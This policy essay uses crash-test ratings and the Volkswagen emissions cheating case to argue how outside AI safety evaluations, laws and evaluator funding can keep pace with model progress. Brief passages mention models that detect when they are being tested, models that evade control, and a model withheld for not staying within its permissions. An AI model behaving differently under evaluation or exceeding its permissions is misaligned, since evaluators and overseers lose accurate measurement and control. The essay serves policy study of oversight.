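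IIHS launched a passenger-side test in October 2017, 16 months after reporting the problem, and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the test may not account for all of the improvement. IIHS thought that some makers had improved their passenger airbags after it said in 2016 that it was considering a rating.

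The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did not have time to crash-test every car itself before giving its safety award, so it let manufacturers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests if the car already had a good driver-side rating. The manufacturers had to follow IIHS's procedure, and IIHS repeated some of the tests to check the results. An AI evaluator short of staff could accept developers' test results in a similar way, provided it had the access to the model it needed to repeat some of the tests.

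### How long crash tests last

IIHS (2025) lists when each of its tests started and ended. Nearly every car had come to do well on the four tests below.

| Test | Years in use | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front (the 40% test) | 1995–2024 | A version with a second dummy in the back seat, from 2022 |
| Side | 2003–2022 | A heavier, faster barrier with 82% more energy, from 2021 |
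| Roof strength | 2009–2022 | No successor; a federal standard now asks for much the same |
| Head restraints and seats | 1995–2022 | No successor yet |

These tests lasted between 13 and 29 years, and some outlived their usefulness. In the 2013 model year, virtually every car was rated good on the 40% test, but the back-seat version was introduced about nine years later. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* describes 15 vehicles that all had good ratings on the original test, nine of which were rated poor on the new one.

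IIHS ran each updated test alongside the old one for a year or two so that buyers and engineers could compare the results, but AI evaluators rarely have that much time.

### Euro NCAP's calendar

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) awards cars up to five stars. Its backers are European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies, but it is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Each member organisation pays to have at least one car assessed each year. Manufacturers can pay for assessments of their own models, but the procedure is the same whoever pays.

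Euro NCAP tells manufacturers years ahead when its tests will change, through roadmaps it has published since 2010. Its Vision 2030 roadmap, published in November 2022, announced that a new rating system would start in 2026 and be revised every three years. Euro NCAP (2025) describes the 2026 version as the largest revision since 2009. It scores a car on safe driving, avoiding crashes, protecting people in a crash and helping rescuers afterwards, and for the first time it checks on real roads whether the car displays the right speed limit. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that work on the 2029 revision has begun.

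A carmaker needs years to redesign a body shell, so a surprise test would mostly measure decisions the company could no longer change. With three years' notice, it can build the improvement into the next model. Publishing the procedure does limited harm, because the usual way to pass a crash test is to build a car that protects the dummy. It does more harm when a carmaker can pass by strengthening only the side of the car that is tested, as happened with the one-sided SUVs.

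### Why manufacturers respond to a voluntary rating

Ratings influence car makers through sales. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* reports that around 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, so a buyer can usually compare a car with its rivals. IIHS gives awards that manufacturers can advertise, and it raises the requirements as cars improve. When IIHS added the small-overlap test to the requirements for its higher award for 2013, only 13 vehicles qualified.

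IIHS surveyed American Volvo dealers to try to measure how the S60's good result affected sales. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) found that 158 dealers sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, an increase of 41%. But the week before the announcement was slow. Among the 156 dealers who gave figures for all four weeks, sales in the week after the announcement were only about 16% higher than in the second week before it.

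The S60's share of Volvo sales is a better measure, because a slow week affects every model. Among the same dealers, that share rose from 31% in the two weeks before the announcement week to 40% in that week and the next. The survey covers only one brand for one month, and the institute that ran the test also paid for the survey. Still, a shift that large gives a manufacturer a reason to care about a rating that no law requires.

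### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Manufacturers could not legally sell a car that failed its emissions test. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its approval on a laboratory test in which the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise, because few drivers speed up and slow down on exactly that schedule without turning the steering wheel.

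Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where it gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

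The discovery came from outside the regulatory agencies. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to do well, which would have shown Europe that stricter limits worked. The university's engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments, drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back.

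Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or the routes. The report did not name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating.

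Outside testers had found the discrepancy, but it took another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen offered a recall, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators, who could keep its cars off the market, made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

Within a week of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, and it kept the details secret. Europe moved more slowly. In 2011, the European Commission's own researchers published on-road measurements showing that diesel cars exceeded their emissions limits. On-road testing with a binding limit began in September 2017 for new types of car and in September 2019 for all new cars, six to eight years after that evidence was published, even though the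 instruments already existed. At first, the on-road limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

### Four conditions, and whether AI testing meets them

One advantage the crash testers had, which would help any outside evaluator, is a funder that gains from accurate results. IIHS is funded by insurers, who pay out less when cars protect people better. IIHS's *Membership* says that its members write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States. The insurers' interest does influence the choice of tests. IIHS rates systems that prevent low-speed reversing crashes, which seldom injure anyone seriously but lead to many claims, though only when it has time to spare. Frontier AI has no funder with so much to gain, though some proposals would give insurers that role. People who warn against having developers pay their own evaluators usually cite credit rating agencies, which collect fees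 from the companies they rate.

Crash testers can also buy the cars they test. IIHS buys most of its cars from dealers. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the organization buys cars anonymously or, if a model isn't on sale yet, picks them at random from early production. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model, but not to an unreleased one or one that a company keeps for its own use. Even a public model usually stays on the developer's computers, so evaluators don't have the model itself in the way that West Virginia's engineers had the cars.

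Announced revision dates are the easiest condition to copy, but Europe's three-year interval is far too long. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 500-fold. Evaluators could instead announce a revision every four months and say which dangers it will cover. They would have to keep the tasks secret, whereas Euro NCAP can publish its whole procedure.

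The fourth condition is a public rating that buyers understand and care about. AI evaluators publish some results, but no common scale covers most models, and their reports often leave out the test conditions. Even with better reporting, public ratings are likely to put less pressure on AI developers than crash ratings put on carmakers when the danger is mainly to people other than the buyer. People who choose a car with a good crash rating protect themselves and their families, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are mostly not the customers who bought the AI model. Diesel exhaust was a similar case, because the driver got the performance and everyone nearby breathed the fumes.

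### Where the comparison fails

A crash test has largely achieved its purpose of making cars safer once every car passes it. But when every AI model gets a top score on a test of hacking ability, the models have become more dangerous, and the evaluator can no longer measure how much. Tests of safeguards are more like crash tests, because a developer that works hard to pass them should end up with a safer product.

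Crash testers can also check their ratings against deaths in real crashes. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good on its original side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the driver-side small-overlap test, the same comparison showed a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes of any kind. AI evaluators can't check their tests this way for the gravest dangers, because calculating such a figure would require many disasters, so a weak test could go unnoticed for longer.

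On-road testing is also harder to copy for AI. The closest equivalent is a study of how models behave in real use, which matters more because some models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI could build such a test from its employees' past tasks, but an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for the records.

Finally, crash testers measure a danger that changes slowly. Cars get heavier and roads get busier, but a collision at 40 mph puts much the same strain on a human body as it did in 1995. IIHS could therefore take 16 months to turn its finding about passengers into a rating and still apply it to the next generation of cars. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold in that time.

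## Giving tests legal force without freezing them

Crash ratings influence car makers without legal force because buyers care about them. AI evaluators can't count on buyers to care, so legislators have begun to write outside assessment into law, and they have to decide whether to name a test. Suppose a law passed in January 2026 had required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Everyone would have known what to measure, and a court could have fined a developer that skipped the test. But within two months the best models reached the test's limit of about 16 hours, after which nobody could have shown that a model's time horizon was above 40 hours.

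A law against "unacceptable risk" would not have aged this way. But someone would have had to decide which risks are unacceptable and how to measure them, and a developer could have disputed every answer.

### Where the laws and bills stand

Illinois is the only American state that makes developers hire an outside auditor. The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the requirement unique but says the law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. Neither of those states required independent audits at the time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

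California then passed two laws about the auditors themselves. The governor signed the first, SB 813, on 9 September. A state agency will designate outside assessors of AI systems, called independent verification organisations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the arrangement as voluntary. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

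Two pending bills would place duties on developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was introduced on 23 July and referred to House committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on it since. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) was introduced and sent to a committee on 29 July.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside testing. The first draft of the Code of Practice introduced that idea, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the finished Code as voluntary. Following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

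| Instrument | Status | Who must use an outside assessor | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Companies that sign it, with two exemptions | The model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety framework |
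| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; rules due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | The risks of an AI system or model |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether the company's policies and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
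| New York A11636 | Introduced July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the company's own framework |

Kalkar and colleagues list smaller steps that other states have taken. Connecticut will try out up to five IVOs, Virginia is studying whether they would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The FRONTIER Act could also displace some of this work because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing and independent verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the Act targets. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned that a similar proposal from OpenAI might override state laws before the federal methods existed. The FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk because the government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and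 the largest developers could then wait up to a year after the first suitable evaluator is licensed before hiring one.

### Four ways to keep a requirement current

The FRONTIER Act's central requirement sets an outcome for developers, whose safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits unsupervised, and models that evade control.

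No model can make that standard obsolete by getting better at a test. But applying it may require numbers that nobody has. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.4% and fails if it is 0.6%, and no existing test can distinguish the two. An evaluator who fails the model will have trouble defending that judgement in court.

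The European Code relies more on a duty to use the state of the art. Companies commit to keeping their safety frameworks at that level, and their elicitation must be at least state of the art, as the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes. When an evaluator publishes a better method, companies may have to adopt it even if no one amends the Code. They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

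A duty to use state-of-the-art tests works only when a better test exists. In the summer of 2026, before METR had replaced its exhausted time-horizon suite, a company using the old suite could have argued that it was using the best test available. The duty gives developers a reason to adopt new tests, but it doesn't fund anyone to build them.

A third approach is to review the requirements on a schedule. New York's bill would have officials review their rules every year for gaps in verification, changes in the market for verifiers and new scientific findings. Illinois requires developers to review their own frameworks every year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about eightfold between yearly reviews.

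Changing a binding federal rule also takes time. Khan points out that officials must publish the proposed change, take comments and give reasons, which protects the public from rules that regulated companies have quietly shaped. If revising a rule took the same 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing the first ones, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost threefold in the meantime.

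The Code reduces this delay by tying reviews to events as well as dates. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if a model's abilities change materially or a serious incident suggests the risks have become unacceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework. The AI Office could use those estimates to tell evaluators when they are likely to need a harder test.

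The fourth approach lets evaluators choose their methods but requires them to file those methods with a public authority. Under SB 813, applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must regularly review its criteria in light of new technology, and each designated IVO must report its methods every year.

The FRONTIER Act would also require applicants to explain how they will keep their methods up to date, and the government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if technological change made its methods obsolete. Ohio's bill likewise makes obsolete methods a reason to revoke a licence. SB 813 lists six matters to consider when suspending or ending a designation, including conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and incompetence. Obsolete methods are not among them, but California might still treat an outdated test as a sign of incompetence.

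Filing seems the most promising of the four, because an evaluator could change its plan without waiting for a new regulation. Its success depends on how easily officials let evaluators amend the plan, and the FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions set out no procedure for amendments. Revocation is also a drastic remedy in a field with a few dozen organisations. Applicants would do better to file a retirement rule for each test, stating the score at which they will stop relying on the test and when they will start building its successor. Officials could then check whether the evaluator followed its own rule instead of arguing about what "obsolete" means.

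### Auditing the policy and testing the model

A company can pass an audit of its conduct even if the test it ran is useless. Suppose its framework promises to run a certain cyber test before every release and to add safeguards if the model solves more than half of it. The auditor finds that the company ran the test, recorded a score of 30% and got the right manager's approval. The company has kept its promise, but if its harness was too weak to bring out the model's ability, the model may be far more dangerous than the score suggests.

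An outside test of the model could reveal that mistake, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the company had skipped another test it had promised to run, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

Illinois requires the first kind. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer's framework must also describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat those assessments. New York's bill is similar.

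The FRONTIER Act includes a yearly compliance audit and a separate assessment of whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate. The adequacy assessment could reveal that a test is no longer informative, even if the company had used it as promised. The bill doesn't prescribe a particular test of the model, so whether the assessment catches such problems would depend largely on the methods in the evaluator's filed plan.

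Only the European Code clearly calls for outsiders to evaluate the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exemptions, one for models already shown to be comparably safe and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exemption could fail just when a new test is needed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that the comparison depends partly on similar benchmark performance. Two models that both score 100% on an old benchmark will look alike even if one is much more capable. The AI Office should therefore reject a benchmark as evidence of similarity once models have reached its ceiling. The second exemption may matter more as demand for evaluators grows, because the qualified ones may all be busy.

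Making companies obey their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that names a test, a score and a response can be caught breaking its word, so promising only "appropriate testing" makes a fine much less likely. New York's bill partly addresses this by requiring the verifier to point out where a framework needs more clarity and detail, but it doesn't require the verifier to judge whether a clear promise is demanding enough.

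### Access, publication and penalties

| Instrument | Access | Frequency | Who receives the results | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Includes the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards | Before a model goes on the market, and again after certain changes | The AI Office receives the company's account | The Commission can demand information or access, or recall a model |
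| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Yearly | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | No right of access | Each IVO reports on its methods yearly | The agency and the legislature | The IVO can lose its designation |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | At least every six months | The government and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
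| New York A11636 | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | Yearly | The developer; the verifier publishes a summary within 60 days | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The information on the Illinois fines comes from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The European powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

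A leading developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between yearly audits and three between six-monthly reports. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by requiring the evaluator to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

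A report's independence depends partly on who sees it first. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive the assessment at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't soften it first. In Illinois, the developer receives the audit and then sends the state a redacted copy, though it must explain its redactions. The developer may also stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, which could make a complicated finding harder to support.

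The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators some reason to admit the limits of their tests. Each report must describe anything that prevented a thorough assessment. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An evaluator that kept quiet about an exhausted test would therefore risk its licence. But the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the licence would be the main thing they could lose.

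An outdated test could also help a company in court. Connecticut lets verified companies use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it. Courts should ask when the evaluator last updated the test, since a company might otherwise get credit for passing one that provided little information about its newest model.

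### Voluntary commitments

A company can change its own safety framework faster than a legislature can change a law. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, rather than a test or threshold set by law, required it to strengthen GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before release. But a company can also drop a hard test just as quickly. Illinois lets developers revise their frameworks but requires them to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. This keeps the tests flexible and gives outsiders a chance to object when a change weakens them.

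The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an evaluator can't use it to force a company to accept a new test. Kalkar and colleagues argue that such self-regulation could weaken independent verification, because the companies still choose and pay their evaluators. The accord may still lead companies to admit outsiders sooner than Illinois's law, whose audits don't begin until 2028.

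Developers have also proposed binding rules, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Khan explains that under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, the American government's institute, CAISI, would test models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An evaluator whose test had just become unusable would be especially likely to miss the deadline. Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That would give the result more force, but it would also make a faulty test much more harmful.

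### When the test runs out a month before release

Suppose all these bills have passed and their rules are in place. On 1 June, an evaluator runs its filed cyber test on a new model, and the model solves every task. The developer plans to release the model on 1 July, but a harder test will take five months to build.

The result still shows that the model can do everything the test measures, but not how much more it can do. The evaluator should report the score as a lower bound and add whatever evidence it can get in four weeks, such as expert red teaming or a trial on a half-finished successor test. The evaluator's legal options differ widely.

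The European Code doesn't tie the evaluator to a filed test, so the evaluator can switch to a better one immediately. If no better test exists, the company must use other evidence to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission could later ask for access or recall the model.

**Illinois and New York.** The annual auditor's report may not be due until long after the release. Even then, the test's ceiling matters mainly if the company's framework promised a test that could still measure its models. New York officials could tighten their rules at the next annual review, but that would be too late for this model.

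California's SB 813 requires an evaluator, which it calls an independent verification organization (IVO), to report changes to the information in its application every year. It doesn't expressly require the evaluator to get permission first, so unless the agency's own rules are stricter, the evaluator could change a test and report the change afterward. But the developer could then end the work or ignore the result, because the bill doesn't require it to hire an IVO.

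**FRONTIER Act.** The evaluator could argue that replacing the test is part of its filed plan for keeping methods current. If it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the following deadlines apply:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | The evaluator sends a supplemental report to the government and the developer |
| 14 | The developer tells the evaluator what it will do |
| 21 | The evaluator gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
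| 28 | The developer sends its response and the evaluator's opinion to the government |

The whole exchange would finish just before a release on day 30, but nothing in it automatically postpones the release. To postpone it, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and then issue an emergency order. An evaluator who reaches that conclusion must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. But an evaluator who can say only that the test no longer gives a meaningful measurement may not have enough evidence to support that finding.

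Even a successful order might end before the new test is ready. According to the sponsors' summary, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. Together they last 135 days, about two weeks less than the five months needed to build the test. The Secretary could renew the final order, but only after making a new finding.

Under voluntary commitments, the evaluator's contract determines whether it can change the test, publish a warning or ask for more time, but the developer decides whether to wait.

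None of these arrangements would delay a release just because the model reached a test's ceiling. Legislators could change that with a default rule for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model reached the ceiling of such a test, the developer would have to treat it as having crossed the next danger threshold until better evidence showed otherwise. The developer could still release the model with the safeguards required at that level. This would give developers a reason to help evaluators finish new tests early. But a harmless model might be restricted because an evaluator was slow, so the rule would need to give developers a quick way to present other evidence.

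### Whether outside findings have changed releases

In the clearest case, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused very few high-risk biology requests with its classifiers off, and OpenAI then changed the model before release. It isn't clear whether the fix delayed OpenAI.

Other findings have changed safeguards or procedures. Anthropic fixed a weakness in its monitoring within a day of a METR researcher reporting it, and OpenAI revised its testing of gpt-oss on the advice of outside reviewers. These examples show that developers act on specific findings when the fix is manageable. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a problem that would take three months to fix, and none of them documents an outside evaluator causing a delay.

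GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-known recent case of a withheld model. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its permissions. Giving up a planned release is a much bigger sacrifice than retraining a model to refuse certain requests, so the case shows that a developer will sometimes act on bad results without a legal order. But the decision came after a summer of public incidents, and outsiders can't tell how often companies have released models despite similar results.

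The new laws may not make such decisions much easier to study. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but not when it withholds one. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Developers would send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Illinois exempts those from public disclosure. Legislators could require a short public notice whenever a safety finding delays or cancels a planned release. The notice would state who made the finding and what kind of test produced it.

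## Paying, choosing and staffing evaluators

Who pays evaluators and who picks them affects whether they can build new tests or only run old ones. A law can require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, but somebody still has to pay for the months of work behind a new test. Customers usually want a result for their next model by a certain date, and nobody is paying yet for the tests they will need a year from now.

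### Regulatory markets, step by step

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government-licensed private organisations do much of the regulating. Their example is the risk that someone uses a model to make biological weapons. They first published the idea in 2019, and the independent verification organisations (IVOs) in recent laws and bills are similar. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, which would be one of the private regulators' customers.

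1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. For biological weapons, the principle is high confidence that the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
2. The government announces when it will license testing companies and when developers must have a contract with one.
3. Applicants submit their methods to a group of experts, who decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean in practice. The group can ask for more as it learns more.
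4. Each developer buys the service from a licensed company. It can compare prices, and it can switch.
5. The government checks the licensees' results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark think competition would produce better methods because it would attract money and talent that governments can't. Investors could back several approaches at once without knowing which will work. Engineers who have built AI systems could start companies to test them. Hadfield and Clark think public employees have neither the incentive nor the freedom to take such risks. A licence that several countries recognise would also give each company more customers, and so more reason to invest.

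Competition between licensees may do little to produce new tests. Hadfield and Clark say licensees would compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence already guarantees that each of them achieves the government's goal. That should reward an evaluator for doing the same red teaming at half the price. It would reward an evaluator much less for looking for a danger nobody else looks for, since its customers would pay more for a higher chance of bad news. A new test would give an evaluator an advantage only when the expert group raises its demands and that evaluator already has a test that meets them. The market was supposed to stop the pace of new tests from depending on how often the government asks for more, but under these incentives it still would.

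Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* claims that IVOs "would be required to constantly evolve standards and methods" as AI develops, but doesn't explain who would enforce this. In Fathom's scheme, IVOs write the technical criteria and developers take part voluntarily, so a developer that disliked a harder test could go to another IVO or do without one. The requirement would have more force in a law that lets officials revoke a licence for obsolete methods, as the FRONTIER Act would.

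There may also be too few frontier AI developers to sustain a healthy market for evaluators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three evaluators shared them equally, each would have two customers, and losing one would halve its income.

### Choosing the most lenient verifier

An evaluator in that position has a reason to be lenient with its customers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, calls this a key design flaw of current IVO proposals, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

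Credit ratings are the usual warning about letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value and the ratings proved unreliable.

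Developers who shop around for an evaluator can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. If there are five evaluators, each with a 30% chance of passing a model that ought to fail, a developer that picks one at random gets a wrong pass 30% of the time. Asking one after another until the model passes raises that to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Making developers disclose every evaluation they commission, including those they abandon, would expose this practice.

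Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the rating agencies. They point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. In a regulatory market, an evaluator that skimped on its work to please a customer could lose its licence. Competitors would have a reason to report it, and officials would have perhaps five or ten evaluators to watch instead of a whole industry.

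Both explanations fit the facts, since the agencies had customers who could leave and nobody to stop them from being lenient. The crisis therefore can't show whether oversight alone would have been enough. Hadfield and Clark's other example suggests that oversight has to be well funded. America's aviation regulator oversaw Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes, but government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the oversight was inadequate.

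### Could a government judge tests it can't write?

Advocates of regulatory markets argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly. But to guard against lenient testing, they rely on governments having enough skill to recognise a bad evaluator. Both can be true only if judging a test is much easier than writing one.

Checking results is sometimes easier than doing the work. Officials can count car accidents without knowing how to design a car, and Hadfield and Clark's examples from driving and banking work this way. For AI, officials could also give evaluators proficiency tests or commission a second evaluator.

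These checks work less well for catastrophic dangers. Engineered pandemics are too rare to judge evaluators by how many they missed. Writing a fair proficiency test for evaluators takes much the same knowledge as writing a test for an AI model, and a second evaluator may miss the same danger as the first.

Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical experts of their own. Under their scheme, governments would need fewer experts than they otherwise would, but those experts would have to be just as good. Some governments already have to buy this expertise from outside. According to METR's account of its funding, a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If Europe adopted licensing and METR applied for a licence, the office would have to judge its own adviser.

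Britain is better placed to judge evaluators' tests because AISI builds tests itself. An institute that had just spent five months building a cyber range would be hard to fool with an easy one. Kalkar and colleagues propose banning overseers from testing, which would give up this advantage. A government could keep this advantage and still avoid the conflict of interest by letting one institute build tests and advise a separate licensing body, as long as the institute didn't compete with the licensees for work.

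### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Under their proposal, the law would require each developer to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. The people who run the fund would be separate from those who decide which evaluators qualify, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

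When a system needs testing, qualified evaluators would bid by submitting a plan. A committee would reject bids that lacked the necessary methods, staff or security, then compare the prices of the rest. It could also rotate work between evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay at agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

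The fund would have five accounts. Four would cover ordinary evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, public reporting, and administration. The fifth, which matters most for keeping tests current, would give open, time-limited grants for shared methods, training, proficiency tests and new evaluators. Different people would review the grants and award the contracts, so an evaluator could propose a test that would annoy its usual customers without risking its next assignment.

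The compulsory fee has precedents. American law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Neither system had to develop new methods nearly as fast as AI testing requires. Kalkar and colleagues have some stake in the proposal, since two of them organise a project to develop shared testing methods, which such grants could support. CNBC reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but also thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

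### Insurance instead of a licence

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Developers would have to insure against the harm their models do, so an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. A lenient insurer might attract more customers, as a lenient verifier would, but it would also pay more claims.

That incentive is strongest for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. It weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what an insurer can pay. If a model has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion a year but the insurer's expected payout is only $5 million. The insurer still has an incentive to measure the danger, but it is a thousandth of the public's.

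The next table compares these arrangements with the ones that exist now. For insurance, it assumes that the insurer picks the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who gains from a better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | The public; the developer if the test prevents an expensive failure |
| Regulatory market | The developer, by law | The developer, from licensed companies | The evaluator, if the test is cheaper or the government starts to demand it |
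| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer decides on access | The public; donors get no financial return |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, with the developer's agreement on access | The government, which gets earlier warning |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Developers, through a fee | A committee | The evaluator, if good work brings more assignments |
| Liability insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |

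### Six months' money for a test nobody has ordered

An evaluator wants to build a test of how hundreds of AI agents behave when they can send one another messages. No developer has asked for it. The work would take four people six months and cost $800,000, assuming each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads. The evaluator also budgets $96,000 for 960 hours of human baselines at $100 an hour, and $100,000 for computing. The total is about $1 million.

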